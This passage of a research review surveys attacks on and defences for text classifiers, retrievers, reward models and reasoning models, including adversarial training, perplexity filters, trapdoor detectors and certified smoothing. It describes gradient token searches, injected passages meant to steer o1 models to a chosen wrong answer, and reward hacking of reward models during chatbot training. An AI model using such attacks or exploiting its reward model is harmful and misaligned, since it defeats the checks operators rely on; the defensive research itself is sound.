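Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 training texts with greedy coordinate gradient, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest unaltered. When choosing from the pool, they favoured recent attacks and those with a high loss. They lengthened the search from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 at the end because the model became harder to fool. Keeping old attacks in the pool should prevent the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues saw, in which good words regained their effect once the filter was no longer exposed to them.

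On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given success rate. They still needed more computation overall, because each round takes more computation in a larger model.

The protection carried over to some attacks the classifiers hadn't met:

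- Models trained against a 64-step search also resisted a 128-step one.
- Training against greedy coordinate gradient protected models of every size against BEAST, which is weaker.
- Training on random tokens did little against greedy coordinate gradient. It lowered the success rate from above 95% to below 75% in small models, and larger ones gained even less.

The main weakness was that no Pythia model trained on suffixes reliably resisted prefixes. One possible reason is that a classifier can resist suffixes by learning to discount whatever comes just before the end of the text, which doesn't help against tokens at the front. Howe and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The lighter defence from He and colleagues was also trained at the end of the text, but they report that it still helped somewhat against prefixes, so the failure may depend on the method. Either way, an operator who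 expects prefixes should train on them.

### Who gains when both sides spend more?

An attacker can respond to a hardened classifier by searching longer. Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly with the computation spent on the attack, whether or not the target has had adversarial training. To interpret the curves, they write ρ for the success rate and κ for the attacker's computation, and use the relation

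log₁₀(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀ κ + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the task. Take a = 0.5 as an invented example. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time then succeeds about 9% of the time with 100 times the computation, and 50% of the time with 10,000 times. A low success rate in a short test therefore doesn't guarantee safety against a patient attacker.

To compare the two sides, they measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. When both quantities are on logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line. If its slope is s, then

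attack computation needed = c × (defence computation)^s.

With a slope of 1, a defender who doubles their spending forces the attacker to double theirs too. Suppose instead that s is 0.5 and c is 1, again as an invented example:

| Defender spends | Attacker needs | Attacker's surplus if they match the defender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 2 times what they need |
| 100 | 10 | 10 times |
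| 10,000 | 100 | 100 times |

The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so attackers gained when both sides doubled their computation. The defender did worse when the attack differed from the one used in training. But larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour, as a higher c in the formula would. If that continued, a large enough model could take more computation to attack than to defend. This extrapolates from models with no more than 12 billion parameters, and Howe and colleagues present it as a possibility.

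"Advantage" here refers to how fast the attacker's and defender's effort grows, not how much effort either needs in absolute terms. The attacker's figure is for a single text, while the defender trains once for all texts, so someone who wants to get a million messages through has to repeat the attack a million times. A universal prefix would avoid this repetition, but the experiments didn't include one.

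The slope also depends on the training method. Howe and colleagues used a slow token search and suggested that latent methods might favour the defender. Later results from He and colleagues suggest the same, at least for Llama, where latent training took less than a twentieth of the computation per step and gave much better protection. Nobody seems to have measured the slope with such a method, and attackers can also find searches that need less computation.

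### Search engines and reward models as one problem

Tamber and colleagues treat retrievers, rerankers and reward models as a single class of text scorer. A retriever finds candidates in a large collection by comparing the embeddings of a query and a passage. A reranker reads the query together with each candidate, then orders the candidates. All three fail when they score a worse text above a better one, which makes success easy to define.

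The tests covered two families of attack. In the first, a search edits an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer until it outscores the good one. The search changes characters and words at random, swaps tokens using HotFlip's estimate, or substitutes words that are plausible in context according to a language model. The second family inserts text. One test adds an unrelated sentence to a good passage or answer and counts a success if the score rises at all. Another, for retrievers and rerankers, inserts the query into an irrelevant passage and counts a success if that passage then ranks first.

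Most of the defences add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. If x′ is the altered version of a text x and S is the score, the penalty is

w · max(0, S(x′) − S(x))²,

where w sets how much it matters. An inserted sentence that lifts the score from 3.0 to 3.4 costs 0.16w, and one that lowers the score costs nothing. The researchers also tried shifting the embeddings and rewarding equal scores for paraphrases, which gave little protection.

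The table compares defences of medium strength. Tamber and colleagues recorded every failed attack as taking 512 steps, the maximum for the search.

| Training | Reranker: steps to win by token swaps | Reranker: inserted sentence raises score | Reward model: steps to win by token swaps | Reward model: inserted sentence raises score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 21.1% | 94 | 2.33% |
| On token swaps | 178 | 21.8% | 258 | 2.04% |
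| On inserted sentences and queries | 52 | 0.20% | 142 | 0.03% |
| Combined | 151 | 0.32% | 272 | 0.03% |

In rerankers, training against token swaps gave little protection against inserted sentences, and vice versa. The rank correlation between the strength of a defence and resistance to the attack it targeted was about 0.75 for both kinds of attack, but the correlation with resistance to the other kind was about −0.05. Reward models were a partial exception, because training on inserted sentences also made token swaps harder.

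The combined method mixes training on random edits, token swaps, inserted text and shifted embeddings. It was close to the best single defence on nearly every attack and sometimes better. But plausible word substitutions still beat the combined reward model 97% of the time, though they needed an average of 83 steps, compared with 49 before.

An adversarial prefix is added to the text, like the inserted sentences, but its tokens are optimised, like the swaps. Tamber and colleagues didn't test that combination. They drew their sentences at random from Wikipedia and a collection of web passages, so the 0.03% doesn't apply to sentences chosen to raise the score. The poor carry-over between attacks suggests that a defender needs at least both kinds of training.

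### What a success rate near 100% can hide

Random edits succeeded against ordinary retrievers 99.7% of the time, and against retrievers given medium-strength training on such edits 94.8% of the time. The training stopped few attacks, but the average number of steps rose from 63 to 161. These averages count each failure as 512 steps, but successful attacks alone also took longer, about 61 steps before training and 142 after.

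A success rate measures only how often an attack succeeds within its budget. If every text needs 60 edits before training and 160 after, the success rate falls from 100% to 0% with a budget of 100 edits but stays at 100% with a budget of 512. Neither result shows that the attack needs 100 more edits per text after training.

Tamber and colleagues showed the effect with a more strongly trained retriever:

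| Search budget | Ordinary retriever | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 64 variants each | 72% | 9% |
| Up to 512 steps, 256 variants each | 99.7% | 78% |

The trained retriever looks almost safe under the smaller step budget but nearly as weak as before training under the larger one. Reporting the number of steps along with the success rate avoids both impressions.

Whether the extra steps protect anyone depends on what limits the attacker. A spammer who needs readers to understand the message can't garble 142 characters or words, but someone who only wants a page to rank first may not mind doing so. An attacker using a short prefix can choose only a few tokens, so a defence that looks useless against 512 edits might still stop most short-prefix attacks.

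### Training a chatbot with the hardened model

Reinforcement learning tests a reward model more severely than any fixed list of attacks. Tamber and colleagues therefore trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with an ordinary reward model and others with reward models hardened by the combined method. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash compare the resulting chatbots on 1,774 prompts.

The judge preferred the chatbot trained with the medium-strength hardened model in 46% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 40% to 43%, depending on how strongly training penalised drift from the original model. The gain is statistically significant but small, between 0.07 and 0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2. The chatbots trained with hardened models also drifted less from their starting point, which would be expected if training found fewer exploits.

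This evidence for less reward hacking is indirect because nobody counted the tricks, and the referee was a language model. The medium-strength reward model was also slightly more accurate on ordinary benchmarks, which could account for some of the improvement. But a more strongly hardened version produced equally good chatbots, even though its loss on ordinary data was slightly higher than the unhardened model's. This makes resistance to attack a more plausible cause.

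### Longer reasoning instead of more training

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an operator can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning alone makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to fool. In one set of tasks, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. An attack succeeded if the model gave a wrong answer that the attacker had chosen, such as 42. As the models used more computation for reasoning, attacks generally succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The models had received no adversarial training for these tasks.

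The benefit was unreliable when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers found cases on which even people disagreed. It was also small for images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that altered images fooled a version of o1 39% of the time at the longest reasoning setting, down from 46%.

They argue that extra reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input, which takes some adversarial training. In one test, they told three vision-language models to ignore text planted in an image, while a gradient attack pushed the models to repeat it. For the model with the most adversarial training, the instruction made the attack harder, raising the attacker's loss after 100 steps from 13.5 to 21.2. For the model with none, the loss fell from 6.4 to 2.9. The experiments all used images, so it's a guess that the same pattern holds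 for text.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust when the attacker couldn't access the intermediate steps. When the attacker could access them, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust.

All this has limited use for the classifiers in this field. A spam filter or a reward model with a single output layer has no reasoning to extend. A language-model judge does, but Zhao and colleagues found that asking judges to reason first didn't reliably stop them from accepting empty answers. These experiments also used models well behind today's best, and newer models may reason more carefully about suspicious text.

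### The price in ordinary accuracy

A word like "nobody" helps to predict contradiction in the usual inference data. A classifier that learns to ignore it becomes harder to attack but loses useful evidence, so it will probably be less accurate on ordinary examples. How much less accurate depends on whether other evidence can make up for the loss.

Theoretical results are mixed on whether robustness requires a tradeoff. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can resist changes of size ε while its decision regions stay close to those of the best possible classifier. The gap is at most proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the best classifier is. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026)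 proves that adversarial training lowers a simplified transformer's ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case. The results don't contradict each other, since the second concerns a much more restricted model. Both deal with small changes to continuous inputs, so they offer only loose guidance about three added words.

In experiments on text, adversarial training usually reduces performance on unaltered texts only slightly, and sometimes not at all. Howe and colleagues found that accuracy on such texts usually held steady or improved during training. Tamber and colleagues found that the combined method raised average benchmark scores from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers, but lowered the score of their smaller reward model from 63.3 to 62.9. In the work of He and colleagues, latent training lowered the accuracy of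 film-review classifiers by one to five percentage points. For Arabic, *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of about 1% to 2% and training times 25% to 40% longer. Attacks with altered diacritics or lookalike characters remained highly effective after this training.

Arockiaraj and colleagues provide the only one of these results that comes from training on universal prefixes. Over 100 rounds, they found new three-word prefixes that make hostile reviews look favourable and retrained the classifier on reviews with those prefixes in front:

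| Training data after the first round | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Accuracy with prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews, plus prefixes on 60% | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews, plus prefixes on all | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Reviews with prefixes only | 83.9% | 48.8% |

The best version still got half of the attacked reviews wrong. Oddly, leaving out the original reviews improved accuracy on unaltered ones, but Arockiaraj and colleagues report a good deal of randomness from round to round, so differences of a few points may mean little. Their prefixes could also contain opinion words such as "captivating". Training a classifier to call a review hostile despite such an opening teaches it to discount real praise.

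Defending against prefixes may well reduce a classifier's accuracy less than defending against changes to pixels. A prefix leaves the original words intact, so a classifier can learn to ignore the added ones without losing any information, whereas a pixel attack alters the evidence itself. Papers on images often make the comparison impossible, though. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises them for omitting the accuracy of an undefended model, without which a reader can't tell whether a hardened model's 84% accuracy is a loss of two points or ten.

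Even with that baseline, average accuracy might not reveal that a filter had learned to treat strange strings as a sign of spam and was blocking more of the legitimate messages that contain part numbers, code or another language. The studies of text classifiers above mostly report accuracy or a similar average, so a mail provider would need the false positive rate on such messages before switching to a hardened filter.

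## Detecting, limiting and ignoring added text

An operator can use a separate detector to look for strange strings instead of retraining the classifier. Other defences work without recognising an attack. Some compute the score so that added text can't lower it, and others hide random parts of the text from the classifier so that a few added tokens rarely matter.

### Improbable text

A search that cares only about the score tends to produce strings that nobody would write. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. The model reads from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of n tokens with the probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

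exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n),

which is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20.

Suppose a 200-token review has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker puts three tokens in front, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The perplexity of the whole text rises only to 23, because the ordinary tokens dominate the average. An operator can instead measure perplexity in a short window that slides along the text, and look at the highest value. A ten-token window with the prefix and seven ordinary tokens has a perplexity of about 257.

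Fluent triggers weaken this filter. If each prefix token has a probability of 1 in 500, the same window has a perplexity of only 53. A harmless window containing an actor's unfamiliar first name and surname, at 1 in 100,000 each, has a perplexity of 110. Any threshold low enough to catch the fluent prefix would also flag reviews that name obscure actors. The BEAST attack builds its suffix from tokens that a language model proposes. When Howe and colleagues slid a ten-token window along 21 texts before and after this attack, the highest perplexity rose in only two.

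An operator can also look at each token's loss, −log p, without averaging. In the example, the loss is about 3 for a review token and 11.5 for a token in the improbable prefix, so three spikes in a row show where the added text is. The operator can delete those tokens and score the text again. If the score barely changes, the odd words were probably a name or a part number. This takes one more run of the classifier for each suspicious text, and it doesn't work on a fluent prefix, which produces no spikes.

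### Planted weaknesses

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, use the trigger search itself to catch attackers. The search follows the gradient towards whatever weakness helps it most, so they plant weaknesses for it to find, called trapdoors:

1. For each label, choose a few trapdoor words, such as "queen gambit" for "favourable".
2. Add them to copies of some unfavourable training reviews, label the copies "favourable", and train the classifier on these along with the original data.
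3. Train a small second network to recognise the pattern that trapdoors produce in the classifier's last layer.

The defender has in effect planted a backdoor. A search for triggers tends to find the trapdoor words or words with a similar effect, and the second network flags them.

In most tests, DARCY detected up to 99% of the triggers and flagged fewer than 2% of harmless texts, with almost no loss of performance on them. But if only one text in 1,000 contains a trigger, even a 2% rate gives the operator about 20 false alarms for each attack caught. Attacking the classifier several times and training a detector on the triggers found is simpler, and it did about as well on three of the four datasets.

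Le and colleagues also tested the trapdoors against attackers who knew more. Against a recurrent network that rated film reviews, some attackers skipped the 20 best candidates at each step of the search. One trapdoor per label then caught only 50% of the triggers, while five caught 88%. Other attackers knew about the trapdoors and trained their own copy of the detector. Detection then fell to nearly zero with one trapdoor per label but stayed above 98% with ten or more. When the attackers had the detector itself, detection fell sharply regardless of the number of trapdoors.

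### Scores that added text can't lower

Adding good words can't get spam past a linear filter that has no negative weights. Added text can only increase the word counts, so it can't lower the spam score, even if the spammer knows every weight and adds thousands of words.

The argument also covers a neural network in which every layer multiplies its inputs by non-negative weights and then applies a function that never decreases. If a layer's inputs can only grow, its outputs can only grow too, and so on up to the score. The argument doesn't cover a network that averages its tokens or uses ordinary attention, because each added token takes weight away from the others.

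The network also has to produce a single score. Many classifiers instead produce one score per label and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so added words can lower the probability of "spam" by raising the score for "legitimate". *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that a non-negative network with one score per label is equivalent to an unconstrained one, so the constraint gives no protection.

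They trained linear spam filters on two public mail collections, using the 10,000 most common words, and attacked them with the words that had the most negative weights:

| Collection and filter | Accuracy without attack | Share of spam caught | Share of blocked mail that was spam | Added words that got all spam through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, ordinary | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 7 |
| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 82.0% | 91.2% | No number works |
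| 2007, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 94.0% | 96.2% | No number works |

This guarantee makes the filter less accurate. On the 2006 collection, the non-negative filter missed 18% of unattacked spam, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary filter. It also blocked more legitimate mail, which matters more to most operators. When a colleague writes about a discount, for example, the filter can't count "meeting" in the message's favour, so it has little evidence that the message is legitimate.

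Fleshman and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because the ordinary filter catches nothing under attack. They suggest using the ordinary filter normally and switching to the non-negative one during an attack, but the operator has to notice the attack. The operator can avoid this problem by blocking every message that either filter flags. Added text can't unblock a message that the non-negative filter already flags, but the operator gets both filters' false alarms.

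In a test on malware, adding harmless-looking bytes to malicious files got 95.4% of them past an ordinary neural detector. It also got 0.6% past the non-negative version, despite a mathematical guarantee that none would get past. The detector filled every file up to a fixed length with a padding marker, and training had made this marker count as slight evidence of malware. The added bytes replaced some of the markers and so removed some of that evidence. The guarantee can fail in a similar way for a text classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens, because a long prefix pushes the end of the message past that limit.

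Non-negative scoring suits tasks like spam detection, where attackers want to move the score in only one direction and good content doesn't cancel out bad content. It doesn't suit sentiment classification, because a favourable review may complain about a dull first act, and the classifier has to let the praise outweigh the complaint. Attackers may also want either label, and they can easily increase a score that words can only raise. A reward model can't use this design either, because it has to give an answer credit for what it contains.

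### Limiting each word

A milder constraint limits how much any single word can lower the score. If no weight is below −W, adding k different words lowers a linear score by at most kW. To overcome a margin of 3, a spammer needs at least 5 words when W is 0.7 and at least 31 when W is 0.1. This limit addresses the weakness Lowd and Meek found in their maximum entropy filter, which had a few very strong good words.

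Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, trained a linear filter with a penalty on its largest weight. They tested it and four filters with other penalties on mail from the 2007 collection, against an attacker who knew all the weights and could add or remove words. The first filter's performance fell the most slowly as the attacker changed more words. Its penalty spreads the weight over nearly all the words, so the filter must store and process more of them, which matters mainly on small devices. Unlike non-negative weights, the penalty only makes the attack longer, and a spammer can usually add more words.

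### Scoring a text in pieces

An operator can get a guarantee against prefixes without constraining the network. The operator cuts the message into overlapping windows of, say, 50 tokens, with a new window starting at every token. The classifier scores each window separately, and the operator uses the highest spam score for the whole message. Adding a prefix or suffix creates new windows but leaves the old ones unchanged, so the highest score can't fall.

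The guarantee holds only if the message is at least as long as a window, because otherwise every window will include some added tokens. The windows must also start at every token, because a prefix would otherwise shift all the boundaries. Tokens inserted in the middle of a message can still break up the windows that contain the evidence. Taking the worst piece, like using non-negative weights, works only for one-sided tasks, since one hostile sentence doesn't make a whole review hostile.

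False alarms are the main drawback, because a long legitimate message has many pieces that the classifier could wrongly flag. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors on a message's 20 pieces are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. To reduce this to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold until the classifier flags only 0.05% of harmless pieces. The filter then misses spam whose evidence is spread thinly over the message. Overlapping windows share most of their tokens, so the classifier tends to make the same mistakes on them, and they raise the chance of a false alarm less than the same number of independent pieces would.

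Jorgensen and colleagues' 2008 defence against good words was of this type, using multiple instance learning, which treats a message as a collection of pieces and counts it as spam if at least one piece is. According to Fleshman and colleagues, when this filter was under attack it caught 74.3% of the spam in the 2006 collection, and 77.2% of the mail it blocked was spam. Both figures are lower than those of the non-negative filter.

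### Voting on random fragments

Randomised smoothing is likely to remove the added tokens before the classifier processes the text. It deletes each token with probability p, classifies what is left, and repeats this thousands of times with different random deletions. The most frequent label becomes the final prediction. Some versions replace tokens with a mask marker instead of deleting them, which keeps the text the same length.

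This leads to a simple certificate. Let v be the share of votes for the correct label when there is no attack, and let the attacker add k tokens. All k of them disappear with probability p^k. When that happens, the remaining fragment is just like a random fragment of the original text, so it gets the correct label with probability v. Even if every other fragment gets the wrong label, the correct label still receives at least

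p^k × v

of the votes. With two labels, the decision can't change if this is more than one half. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier or about how the attacker chose the tokens. The table shows the largest k for which it works:

| Share of tokens deleted | Tokens left from 200, on average | k if v = 99% | k if v = 80% | k if v = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
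| 90% | 20 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 95% | 10 | 13 | 9 | 3 |

A useful certificate therefore requires deleting most of the text, so the classifier has to recognise spam from at most a tenth of the words.

An operator sees only the text that arrives, which may already contain a prefix, but can apply the same inequality in reverse. Suppose p is 0.9 and 1% of the votes on a received message are for "spam". If 20 of its words were added, the original message's spam share was at most 0.01/0.9²⁰, or 8%, so those words can't have turned it from spam into legitimate mail. An operator worried about ten added words can block every message with a spam share of at least 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or 17%. This blocks any message that would have been voted spam without the added words, but it also blocks more legitimate mail.

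### How many words the certificates cover

Early certificates for text covered only replaced words. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that inserting a single word voids these certificates, so they offer no guarantee against a prefix. The newer *CluCERT* (2025) still smooths by substitution, masking random words and filling the gaps with similar ones before taking the vote. *CERT-ED* deletes words instead, and its certificate covers any mixture of added, removed and replaced words up to a stated total.

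*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts, which usually have more to spare. The table shows its results for a RoBERTa classifier with two minimum deletion rates. The certified changes are averages over all test texts, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy, at least 90% deleted | Changes certified | Accuracy, at least 95% deleted | Changes certified |
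|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.3 | 97.7% | 11.6 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.7 | 96.2% | 9.6 |
| Film reviews, two classes | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.9 | 85.3% | 4.3 |
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 69.3% | 57.0% | 1.0 | 48.4% | 1.4 |

For spam, the certificate reduces accuracy almost not at all, probably because many different words in a message indicate that it is spam. A review's rating, by contrast, can depend on one "not", which most of the fragments omit. The certificates for spam would cover a typical three-word prefix but not 50 good words added to each message. Non-negative weights would stop both attacks but would reduce accuracy much more.

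Each certificate takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, or about two to four seconds per text on a data-centre graphics processor. Because the votes are a random sample, the certificate holds with 95% confidence. It guarantees only that the decision won't change, so a wrong decision can also be certified.

*CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applies masking and voting specifically to universal triggers. Its guarantee requires the probability of masking the whole trigger to exceed one half, which is the rule above for a unanimous vote. That requires masking more than 71% of the words for a two-word trigger and more than 79% for a three-word one. The main experiments masked 70%, so by this rule the guarantee covers only one-word triggers.

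On short film reviews, the defence reduced the success rate of triggers like those Wallace and colleagues introduced from 96.9% to 50.6% against a RoBERTa model. Accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell, from 92.5% to 85.5%. Masking and voting alone did worse on both counts, with 79.9% attack success and 80.8% accuracy. Lou and colleagues improved on this by searching for prompts that help the model classify heavily masked text and letting five such prompts vote. These success rates were measured with particular triggers, so unlike a certificate, they don't limit how often a better trigger could succeed.

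### Testing with an informed attacker

Defenders should assume that attackers will learn how a defence works and adapt to it. The guarantee from a certificate or a non-negative score still holds against such attackers, provided that the program matches the proof and the attacker stays within the stated limits. A detector has no such proof, so its detection rate on existing attacks is weak evidence of how well it will handle adaptive ones until someone has searched for triggers that fool both the classifier and the detector.

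DARCY failed this test. Peng, He and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, built an attack specifically against it. These are the results for film reviews with five trapdoors per label:

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with new triggers | Old triggers detected | New triggers detected | Harmless texts flagged in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 75.5% | 0.7% | 99.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
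| Recurrent network | 77.7% | 24.5% | 100% | 36.1% | 19.6% |
| BERT | 81.1% | 15.5% | 91.7% | 49.8% | 30.5% |

For the convolutional network, the detector flagged the new triggers less often than it flagged harmless reviews. The attack relied on the detector's output, and Le and colleagues had already seen detection fall sharply against attacks that did this. Peng and colleagues also tested whether more trapdoors would help, but planting 50 of them reduced the convolutional network's accuracy by about 35%.
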